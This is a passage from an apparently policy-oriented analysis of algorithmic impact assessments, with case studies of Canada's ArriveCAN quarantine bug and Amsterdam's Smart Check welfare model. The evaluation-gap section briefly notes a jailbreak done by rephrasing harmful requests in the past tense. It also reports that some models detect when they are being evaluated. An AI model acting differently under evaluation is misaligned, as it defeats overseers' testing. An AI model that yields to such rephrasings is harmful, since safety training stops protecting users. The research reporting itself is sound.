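Barrett and colleagues held the case to the demanding standard of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. They had little contact with the company, which may have done some of the missing analysis without publishing it. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do. That openness allowed them to find the faulty step, whereas an AIA containing only a list of harms and a score would have given them much less reasoning to check.

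Such scrutiny takes time. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on a single round of comments, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. A benefits agency could do a smaller review of claims software, but it should expect to spend more than the seven to eleven hours that the NMIP process requires from an applicant's team.

### The gap between tests and real use

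A safety case still relies on test results, and for general-purpose AI these are often a poor guide to what happens after launch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than a hundred experts, calls this the "evaluation gap".

In one study, researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. A developer could easily regard a friendlier tone as cosmetic, repeat the usual benchmarks and see nothing wrong. The study also supports testing, since researchers caught the problem once they tested for these errors.

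Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Bengio and colleagues do not report how many, so the finding shows that the hazard exists but not how common it is.

They give several reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer through shortcuts without the ability the test is meant to measure. People also use general-purpose systems in more ways than any tester can try. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists, but it relies on the same international report, so it adds little new evidence.

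Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable guarantees that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The formula for clean trials produces a number for any test, but that number is meaningful only if the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face. The benefits agency can get fairly close to such a sample, because next month's claims will mostly resemble last month's. The developer of a general chatbot has no list of what people will type, so it has nothing to sample from. Evidence from before launch is therefore much stronger for a system with one narrow job, and it weakens each time people put the system to a new use.

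Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given Codex, its coding tool. The model received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of how the model would behave for OpenAI's staff than invented tasks would provide, but the company says it does not directly measure safety for outside customers, who use the model differently. Some 2026 models also show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra.

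The benefits agency could run a realistic trial more easily than OpenAI can. For three months before launch, it could have the software sort every new claim in the background while caseworkers carried on as usual, and compare the results. The claims would be current and representative, and there would be many more than 3,000 of them. But the caseworkers would not see the software's output, so the agency would still not know how they would treat a claimant the software had marked for the fraud team.

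## Why can assessors not foresee every consequence?

Caseworkers' reactions are only one kind of consequence that an assessor can miss before launch. Assessors miss other kinds for different reasons, so a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

### How foresight fails

People find new uses for a system. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the American research institute Data & Society, notes that critics of Clearview AI, a commercial face-recognition app, feared that abusers would use it to identify potential victims in public. An assessor who studied only how accurately police could match suspects would have had little reason to consider this use.

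The system or its surroundings may also change after the assessment. In 1974 the US Army Corps of Engineers predicted that clearing rock from a shipping channel near Boston would let deeper tankers use it. The main customer for deep tankers was a power station, which closed around the time the work finished. Between 30 and 50 deep ships came each year before the project, but only 15 to 25 came each year afterwards. The case appears in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of conference papers.

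People adapt to a system once they learn how it behaves. If welfare advisers notice that claims with two payslips from the same week go to the fraud queue, some will tell clients to hold one back. The software then works from incomplete claims, and clients who took the advice may later have to repay money.

Systems also affect one another. Suppose a city's housing office automatically sends an eviction warning after 21 days of unpaid rent, and claims in the benefits agency's slow queue take 25 days to process. Both systems do what their owners intended, yet a tenant with a valid claim gets the warning. An assessor who sees only the benefits agency's file would not find this problem.

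Some harms appear only after a system has been used widely or for a long time. Between 1853 and 1855 the US War Department surveyed possible railway routes to the Pacific across more than a million square miles. Thompson and Wetzel, two Montana state officials who wrote about the surveys for the same conference, point out that the reports did not mention the railway's worst environmental effect, the near-extinction of the bison, the continent's most important wild animal. Software can reach a large scale much faster than a railway. If it misreads payslips, it does so in every office from the first day, whereas a clerk's mistakes affect only the cases at one desk.

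Finally, assessors may know too little about the lives of the people affected. Before the Trans-Alaska Pipeline was built, Inuit leaders worried that the project and the workers it would bring in would change their whole way of life. According to Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, the official study covered ecological effects but did not fully examine the social effects on the Inuit, and supporters used it to justify building the pipeline.

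### What nobody knew and what nobody asked

The pipeline study is a poor example of the limits of human knowledge because the Inuit leaders had already seen the problem. Any missed harm should be judged by whether somebody could have found the relevant fact at the time, with effort proportionate to the stakes.

Several American cases fail that test. In 1977 the Department of Housing and Urban Development assessed a new suburb beside a police firing range in Virginia and wrote that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range. In 1983 some military police shot badly, and a few dozen stray bullets hit several houses and yards. In another case, an impact occurred that the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted and the Corps of Engineers had flatly denied.

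The Corps also dredged Tacoma Harbor in Washington State without anticipating that this might stir up poisons in the mud. Later studies showed that the mud was toxic. The Corps did not know this when it wrote its statement, but it might have found out by sampling the mud.

The closure of the Boston power station is harder to classify. The Corps could hardly have known when the station would close, but it could have seen that the benefits of deepening the channel depended heavily on one customer. Assessors can often identify an important assumption without being able to predict when it will fail.

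The benefits agency faces both kinds of ignorance. It cannot know which new benefit the government will create in three years, but a few welfare advisers could tell it that people with two employers often have two payslips from the same week. An assessor who called the payslips unforeseeable too would be excusing a failure to ask.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Assessors face a problem of timing that *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls the dilemma of control, and better questions do not solve it. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know its social effects. By the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. Entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale all make a mature technology harder to change.

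The agency can drop the claims software with an email before it signs a contract. Three years later, it may have moved half its caseworkers to other jobs, and the housing office may have built its own software around the three queues. By then the agency knows much more about who waits too long, but changing or dropping the software has become expensive.

Collingridge proposed putting less effort into predicting social effects and more into keeping the ability to respond to them. He wanted decisions that people could reverse, correct and adapt. For the agency, that might mean a short contract, records that another supplier's software can read, and enough trained caseworkers to go back to sorting by hand.

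This flexibility costs money. Suppose the spare caseworkers cost £300,000 a year, and withdrawing faulty software slowly would do £3 million more damage than withdrawing it quickly. Keeping the caseworkers is worthwhile if the chance of needing to withdraw the software in a given year is above 10%. But the agency has to guess that chance before it has much experience with the software.

Reversing a decision also does not always undo its effects. The agency can switch the software off in an afternoon, but a claimant who lost a flat because of a late payment will not get it back. If the harm would be permanent, the agency needs to prevent it or limit how many people are exposed.

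Another reply is that the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the conditions for knowledge and for control as "often in tension", and traces the dilemma to the fact that technologies usually spread before their effects become evident. A staged launch changes that order a little. The agency could use the software in one office for six months and watch how caseworkers treat flagged claimants before other offices depend on it. The agency would still miss harms that appear only at full scale or after several years.

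The dilemma applies to software even though developers can change code at any time. Code is often the easiest part to change, while staffing, contracts and other offices' systems take longer. A supplier that can fix the software overnight can also introduce a new fault just as quickly.

The power to change course is also of little use if nobody has to exercise it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his work in light of concerns about accountability and public engagement, which apply to the agency too. It could keep its spare caseworkers for years and never call on them if the claimants stuck in the slow queue have no way to make it do so.

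### How accurate have environmental predictions been?

The best evidence on how well assessors predict comes from environmental assessment, because agencies have kept old forecasts that researchers can compare with what happened. Few researchers have made that comparison. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only "a handful of studies".

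Paul Culhane's study, in the volume from Environment Canada, covers 29 American projects, including dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing. His team drew a random sample of 150 impact statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose the 29 projects partly because they were convenient to travel to and had several years of results. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. The team tried to check 239 impacts, using official records and 120 interviews with people who knew the projects.

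Culhane had planned to pool the results in a statistical model, but the forecasts were too varied and the data too patchy. The researchers instead compared each forecast with what happened and put it in one of 17 categories, which fall into four groups.

| What the researchers found | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was close, or arguably accurate in a complicated case | 69 | 29% |
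| The forecast was not wrong, but it was vague, obvious or not yet due, or correctly predicted no clear impact | 85 | 36% |
| The forecast was partly wrong, or its accuracy was doubtful | 65 | 27% |
| The forecast was clearly wrong, or missed or badly understated a harm | 20 | 8% |

The study can therefore be cited to show that only 8% of forecasts failed badly, or that only 29% were good. Much of the difference comes from vague forecasts. One statement predicted that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new housing development in Minnesota. Culhane points out that this would have fit anything from a fall in enrolment to a doubling. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability.

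Buckley's Australian study was stricter, keeping only important, quantified predictions that he could test scientifically. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that he reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. The average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points. This figure measures how close the predictions came on average, not the share that were right. Predictions that were too optimistic tended to miss by more, with average accuracy of 33% for impacts that turned out worse than predicted and 53% for those that were as predicted or milder.

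The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Culhane gave vague forecasts a fairly good rating because he could not show that they were wrong, while Buckley left them out.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), a later British study of the same problem, covers 865 predictions about 28 projects. The researchers could check only 488, mainly because the others were vague, lacked data or depended on time. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the predictions they could check but only 44% of all 865.

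All these scores concern impacts that somebody had predicted. The record on unpredicted impacts looks better at first. Culhane's team found three in 29 projects, and only the one in Tacoma was harmful. The team also found five impacts that the statements had badly understated. The British researchers found six unpredicted impacts in 28 projects.

In a smaller study, *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, Morrison-Saunders (1996) recorded 75 actual impacts from six projects in Western Australia and classed 14% of them, about ten, as unexpected. That is nearly two per project, compared with one for every ten American projects. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and so may the method, since Culhane's team relied on interviews to find unexpected impacts and people can report only what they have noticed.

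### What carries over to software

The effects of software should be easier to predict and check than those of a dam in one respect, because the agency's computers can record every claim, queue and waiting time. Culhane often could not find adequate data on wildlife or water. An agency therefore has less excuse for a vague prediction, such as "delays may affect some vulnerable groups", than a biologist who has no data on fish numbers.

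Environmental assessments may also have predicted social effects more accurately than readers expect. Culhane rated forecast accuracy from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and social forecasts had the highest average, 3.00, compared with 2.80 overall. But these included forecasts of school enrolments and blasting vibration, which are easier to predict than whether a caseworker will distrust someone flagged for fraud. Forecasts about controversial impacts averaged only 2.29, and AIAs often concern disputed effects.

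Other differences make the effects of software harder to predict than those of a dam. A dam stays where it was built, but a supplier can sell the same model to another agency for another purpose. Claimants and their advisers also change their behaviour after reading advice on how a system works. The 29 American statements are also half a century old, and nobody should treat their 29% or 8% as an expected rate for an AIA.

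The assessors covered most kinds of impact that researchers later noticed, but they often misjudged how large the impacts would be or were too vague about size to be checked. An AIA can therefore contain a long and sensible list of harms and still give a poor idea of how bad each will be.

### Finding more harms, or predicting them correctly

Assessors can add possible harms to their list with public workshops, written scenarios, databases of past incidents or language models. They can easily count the harms they add, but a higher count does not show that they foresaw more of what happened.

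Suppose two teams assess the claims software before launch, and a year later the agency has found 12 actual harms. Team A warned of 20 harms, including 8 of the 12. Team B warned of 60, including 10 of the 12. Team B missed fewer harms, but 50 of its warnings did not come true, compared with 12 of Team A's. Team B did better if its extra warnings took little effort to check, and worse if they distracted the agency from the serious ones.

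Each prediction must also specify a group, an effect, a size and a date, because a vague entry such as "some claimants may suffer" will always come true. The scorer must check whether a warning led to a successful mitigation, since the warning will otherwise look like a false alarm. In Western Australia, about 150 predictions had no matching impact, and Morrison-Saunders found that managers had prevented the impact in roughly a third of those cases.

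The classroom study of three assessment forms could not score predictions at all, because the students' chatbots were imaginary.

Public workshops are best suited to finding harms that officials miss because they live differently from claimants. If a problem affects 2% of claimants, the chance that a random group of ten includes at least one person with the problem is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The agency would need about 150 people to raise that chance to 95%. The NMIP process has panels of eight to twelve, so organisers of such panels should look for people in unusual circumstances rather than choose participants at random. Data & Society also warns against treating a few people as proxies for a whole community, or repeatedly asking the same advocacy groups for unpaid help.

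Written scenarios are better for new uses, adaptation and interactions, because the writer has to say what each person or system does next. Such an exercise might produce the eviction warning. But a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If it has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 17% chance of happening. The agency may learn more from finding a step it could block than from debating whether the scenario will come true.

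Incident databases show assessors what has gone wrong elsewhere, which should prevent some repeat failures. But they contain only harms that somebody recognised and reported. A wrongful arrest is likely to make the news, but a claimant who never learns that software closed an underpaid claim will not report it. Databases also seldom record how many times a system worked without incident, so an assessor cannot calculate an incident rate from the number of entries.

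A language model can list a hundred possible harms in a minute and rewrite them for each group of claimants. Given the agency's rules and the housing office's, it might well flag that 25 days is longer than 21. However, it may have little information about local practices that nobody has written down. Testing the model on old cases is also hard, because when it seems to predict a famous failure, its training data may have described that failure.

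A fairer test would use systems that have not launched. The agency could have a workshop, a scenario team and a language model each produce a dated list of predicted harms for the claims software, and keep the lists sealed. A year later, independent reviewers could compare them with complaints, successful appeals and a random sample of files. The comparison would show, at least for one system, which method correctly predicted the most harms and how many false warnings each method produced.

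### Why incomplete foresight is still useful

An assessor can get a prediction wrong and still help. One of the Western Australian projects was a dam on a seasonal brook where lampreys, eel-like fish, travel upstream to spawn. The assessors predicted that the lampreys would get past the dam overland, but the wall and the earthworks blocked them. The managers were watching for this, so they saw the failure, smoothed the wall and added a mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that the changes worked.

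Morrison-Saunders found the same pattern across the six projects. Of the 75 impacts, 31 needed a response and 28 got one, including 18 that assessors had predicted inaccurately or not at all. He suggests that the assessments alerted managers to possible trouble and led them to set up management systems that could also deal with surprises. With only six projects and no comparison group, he could not show that the managers would have done worse without an assessment. But they carried out 92% of their planned measures, and most of those plans dated from before construction.

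Peter Duinker, in a paper for the same conference as Culhane's, argued that forecasts are "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Culhane defended imperfect statements, replying that Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and expose their plans to public scrutiny, neither of which requires numbers. Culhane is right that an unquantified warning can improve a decision before launch. Duinker's argument is stronger after launch, because staff need to know what result would show that the forecast was wrong.

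The Boston channel project also included such a forecast. The Corps promised that no blast would shake the nearest building on shore at more than 0.5 inches per second, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23. The highest was 0.53, compared with the 0.52 that the consultant measured in the same house when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor.

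The benefits agency could write its predictions in the same way. It might predict that people with several employers will wait at most three days longer than other claimants, measure the difference every week, and name an official who must pause the software if the difference exceeds three days. To find errors that do not affect waiting times, it could recheck a random sample of decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong and staff recheck 50 a week, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance within six weeks.

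These measurements cover only the harms that somebody has predicted. The agency also needs ways to hear about unpredicted harms, such as a regular call with welfare advisers and a place for caseworkers to record anything odd. The lack of follow-up also makes later assessments worse. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, wrote that it had "greatly hampered" the development of methods for predicting ecological effects.

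A fixed date for reassessment is useful for slow changes, but some events should bring it forward. The agency should reassess when the supplier updates the model, a manager wants to use the fraud queue for something new, the housing office changes its rules, or advisers start telling clients to withhold payslips. It should also reassess before it gives up the spare caseworkers, because any harm discovered after that will take longer to stop.

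## What has happened to systems that were assessed?

ArriveCAN, a Canadian border app, changed many times after the government assessed it, and one update sent about 10,200 vaccinated travellers false orders to quarantine. Amsterdam's welfare office assessed a fraud-screening model far more thoroughly, tried it on live applications and then abandoned it. Both cases have unusually full records of what the assessors expected and what happened afterwards, but two cases are too few to establish how well assessments work in general.

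### How ArriveCAN sent false quarantine orders

The government launched ArriveCAN in April 2020 and had made it compulsory by March 2021 for people arriving by air or land, according to Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022). The app determined which travellers were exempt from the 14-day quarantine because they were fully vaccinated.

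In October 2021, the Public Health Agency of Canada completed an AIA, *ArriveCAN Proof of Vaccination Recognition*, for software that scanned travellers' vaccination records. The agency rated the software Level II on Canada's four-level scale, partly because it considered the effects reversible and brief. If the app could not recognise a record, a border officer would inspect it and decide what the traveller had to do.

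The fault came eight months later, in version 3.0, released on 28 June 2022. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), the app stored a value for "exempt from quarantine" for each traveller. The value was "false" by default, and the app was supposed to replace it with the correct one after checking the traveller's details. It failed to do this for Apple users who selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, so the value stayed "false" however many vaccinations the travellers had.

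Border officers did not catch the error because they used a separate program that did not display ArriveCAN's value. That program made its own calculation and correctly showed these travellers as exempt. ArriveCAN's value would change only if an officer changed something in the traveller's file, and the officers had no reason to, since everything on their screens was right.

The travellers therefore crossed the border without any instruction to quarantine. The app then sent them notices telling them to quarantine and report on their health, or risk fines of up to $5,000. It also passed the wrong value to the Public Health Agency, whose staff could phone people who did not respond. The officers provided human review and reached the right answer, but the app used a different one.

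The border agency identified the fault on 14 July, after travellers complained, and fixed it on 20 July. The Public Health Agency emailed the affected travellers on 26 July. Anyone who crossed on 28 June and obeyed the notice would have finished their quarantine on 12 July, two days before the agency found the fault. People who crossed as late as 12 July could have served the full two weeks before the email arrived, though nobody knows how many did. The government could correct its database, but the effect on these people was not reversible or brief.

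### The tests and the agency's defence

Before releasing version 3.0, the Canada Border Services Agency had run more than 1,800 test cases and over 2,700 regression tests, which check that an update has not broken existing features. The fault affected 0.5% of all submissions in the weeks it was live, so a random sample of 1,800 real submissions from that period would have included about nine affected ones. But testers choose which situations their test cases cover, so running many of them reveals little about situations they left out. After the incident, the agency added 100 regression tests for the save feature.

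The agency argued that nobody can find every error before a release and that "reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection". It had produced 177 releases in two and a half years because the government renewed its emergency orders every 30 or 60 days and often changed the requirements. The agency said this had forced it to compromise its normal practices.

The Privacy Commissioner's office agreed that perfection was too high a standard and that automatic monitoring would probably have missed a fault this rare. But the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form was unusual, and no urgent change in the rules explained the error. The agency also knew about the danger. Since at least April 2022, the app's contact page had offered a form for people who had received quarantine notices despite qualifying as vaccinated.

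The office concluded that the agency had not taken all the reasonable steps the Privacy Act requires to keep its information accurate. The office expected the most rigorous testing for the errors that could hurt people most. The agency disagreed and refused to correct the travellers' records, then told the office that it had corrected them on the day the report went to Parliament.

### What a better assessment could have caught

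No AIA questionnaire would have found the bug in the save button, but a better assessment could have found the weakness that let the bug cause thousands of false orders.

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, noticed a contradiction in the published assessment. The Public Health Agency wrote in one answer that decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement" and in another that the app would only assist human decision-makers. Scassa told Global News that the two answers could not both be true. Nobody had approved these notices, but to find out which answer was true, an assessor would have had to follow a quarantine order from the traveller's phone to the notice and ask who had approved it.

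The timing was also poor. Matt Malone, a law professor, told a parliamentary committee that the only assessment he knew of came a year and a half after the app's launch. He said the government should also have reassessed the app at each significant update but had just released the new versions, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. The October 2021 assessment concerned the scanning of vaccination records, so even flawless answers might have left out the notices. A new assessment in June 2022 would at least have given somebody a reason to examine the notices.

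A higher rating alone might not have helped. Under the Canadian rules as they stood in 2024, Level III required a human to make the final decision, and ArriveCAN already appeared to meet that requirement. The Privacy Commissioner's office suggested a more specific rule, that a harmful consequence should follow only when an identifiable person takes a deliberate step to start it. If the app had been unable to send a quarantine notice until an officer recorded that the traveller must quarantine, this bug and many others that nobody had thought of would have been harmless.

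That rule is easier to propose with hindsight, and it would leave some unvaccinated travellers without a notice if officers forgot to record a decision. But an assessor could have considered it by asking what would happen if the app was wrong about a vaccinated person, without predicting anything about Apple phones or saved forms. The form on the contact page suggests that staff had already thought of that possibility.

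### How Amsterdam built and assessed Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm used to look for childcare benefit fraud. The officials behind Smart Check wanted to avoid another scandal. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, covers their work.

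When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of the applications that had problems. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

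The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model whose predictions staff could understand fairly easily.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, staff carried out a DPIA, an AI impact assessment, a human rights and algorithms assessment, and other reviews. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

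City staff first presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's feedback led staff to use fewer variables and to remove age, but the council still objected to the whole idea. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

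### What the city meant by fair

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives detailed results for the first model. That model could appear to treat applicants without Dutch nationality fairly or unfairly, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
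| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

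That choice can put blameless non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to need investigating, leaving 53% and 40% who had done nothing to justify a flag. If the model wrongly flagged an equal share of each whole group, the mistakes would fall on a smaller pool of blameless people among the non-Dutch applicants. Each of them would be about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation than a blameless Dutch applicant. The gap would be smaller among ordinary applications, where far fewer people need investigating.

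Testing cannot determine which measure is right. An assessor can record the choice, explain who it disadvantages and consult the people affected. Amsterdam did consult them, but the Participation Council objected mainly to the screening itself.

### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they automate a task, and found that the caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction.

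To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. For Western applicants they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between migration background and suspicion.

On the test data, the change almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that the change had widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked for.

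The city then used the reweighted model on incoming applications for about three months in 2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model, test | Reweighted model, test | Reweighted model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Roughly equal | Dutch |

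The live model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The training data may have been part of the reason. More than half of the past cases in it were "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a cut-off that suited the training data would flag too many people in live use. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the cut-off, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

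Chance may have contributed to the gap. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 104 of the 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 127 of the 800 women. If the model treated men and women identically, a gap that large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. These group sizes are invented, but they illustrate how little a three-month pilot can show about fairness between groups, even when it includes every application.

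Accounts also differ on what the city could compare the live results with. The Pulitzer Center account describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and left no such comparison. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register describes a check by enforcement staff after the model had flagged someone. That check could catch a wrong flag, but it would not show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

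Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another year to test and refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias.

### Did the assessment fail, or did the testing succeed?

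The city arguably acted as it should. It set out what the model had to achieve, tested it first without consequences for anyone, limited the live trial and stopped when the results were bad. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If it had trusted the reweighted model's test results and rolled the system out permanently, many more people would have faced needless investigations before anyone noticed.

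Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite lesson. He told the reporters that the city had used every tool in "the responsible-AI tool kit" and still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. Before the pilot, he had warned that reweighting by nationality could put other groups, such as migrant women, at risk. The published live results do not confirm that example because they are not broken down by gender and nationality together, but the wider gap for parents is the kind of side effect he meant.

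Amsterdam's city council learned of the project in the month the city had planned to start the pilot, after years of work. By then the city had spent most of the money, so the council had no chance to debate beforehand whether to profile welfare applicants. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, objected to this and asked what else the city might have done with the money, such as hiring people to talk to residents.

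The testing established whether the model was fairer and more effective than caseworkers, which was what the city had asked. The assessments were weaker on whether the city should build the model at all. Only the Participation Council pressed that question, and the city set its answer aside. The Participation Council's objection did not depend on the pilot's results, so even a perfectly balanced model would not have resolved it.

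Stopping the project also did not make the welfare office fair, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

The city last changed its entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025. The entry marks the model as out of use, but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and identifies applications for investigation better than staff do. Those were reasonable conclusions from the tests before the pilot, but the live results contradicted them. The entry does not include those results or explain why the city stopped.

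### Do assessments change decisions?

The Participation Council's feedback led the city to remove age and several other variables from Smart Check before launch. But the city decided to stop because of the live results, which it would have seen with or without a human rights assessment. Researchers have to look at more than famous cases to learn whether assessments themselves make a difference.

The Dutch government funded the most relevant trial, asking Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists, in 2023 to guide public bodies through the same kind of human rights assessment that Amsterdam had used. It is called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), or IAMA in Dutch. *Pilots for the Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2025), an entry in an OECD database, puts the number of pilots at 16. Straatman, Muis and colleagues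 (2024) write in *FRAIA in action* that Utrecht and Rijks ICT Gilde supervised eight each, but they list only 15, one of them unfinished.

A typical pilot took five hours over two or three sessions. Between three and twenty people took part, including lawyers, technical staff and sometimes the outside developer. They worked through the questions together, and a moderator kept the discussion moving.

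Participants liked the assessment. Those who had doubted its value were always pleasantly surprised, and some said they had learned why colleagues had made particular choices. In some pilots, ethical problems came up that were serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible for it. One participant said the assessment had revealed things the organisation needed to act on, even outside the project.

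This is good evidence that the sessions started useful conversations, but weaker evidence that they changed any systems. Nearly all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or put into use, by which point the easiest changes were no longer possible. In principle, Utrecht's supervisors did not have access to the completed documents, and they gathered feedback on the process rather than on the algorithms. Straatman and colleagues therefore report what participants thought of the exercise, but not how many designs changed or projects stopped.

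The participants had also all volunteered, and the organisers had to look beyond municipalities because too few of them applied. Straatman and colleagues point out that volunteers already had some motivation and were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a later journal article by the same facilitators, draws on the same fifteen exercises, so it is not independent confirmation.

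Straatman and colleagues write that the tool "does not test; it facilitates". If participants conclude that an algorithm has a disproportionate effect on human rights, they have a reason to change or stop it, but a favourable conclusion does not mean that the organisation should go ahead. Five hours often left no time to examine data quality or performance, the problems that later caused Smart Check to fail.

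The government revised IAMA in February 2026. According to Digital Government, its website for professionals, the new version fits better with practical experience and the EU's AI Act. The revision was sensible, since the pilots had produced complaints about unclear questions and overlap with DPIAs, but a better form does not by itself show that an assessed system is safe.

*AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes an experiment called Open Loop, which Facebook supported and helped to design. In late 2020, ten European AI companies each chose one of their own products and simulated an assessment of it under a draft law. Most considered only how the system functioned, for example whether its data were biased, and missed wider effects such as people relying on it too much. Many also skipped the steps of rating each risk's severity and judging what risk remained after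 mitigation.

The organisers then gave the companies a guide with examples of harms and mitigations. After reading it, all ten said they would change their assessment. That is a strong result about how guidance affects what companies would write in a simulation, but it doesn't show that they would build their systems differently. Facebook also had an interest in how governments regulate AI, and Andrade and Kontschieder recommended a flexible procedure over fixed rules for particular sectors.

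### What happens when assessment is routine

Volunteers in a pilot have help and goodwill. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in 17 countries who work on privacy assessments as part of their jobs, including the DPIAs that European law has required since 2018. Privacy assessments are narrower than AIAs, but organisations have had much more time to get used to them.

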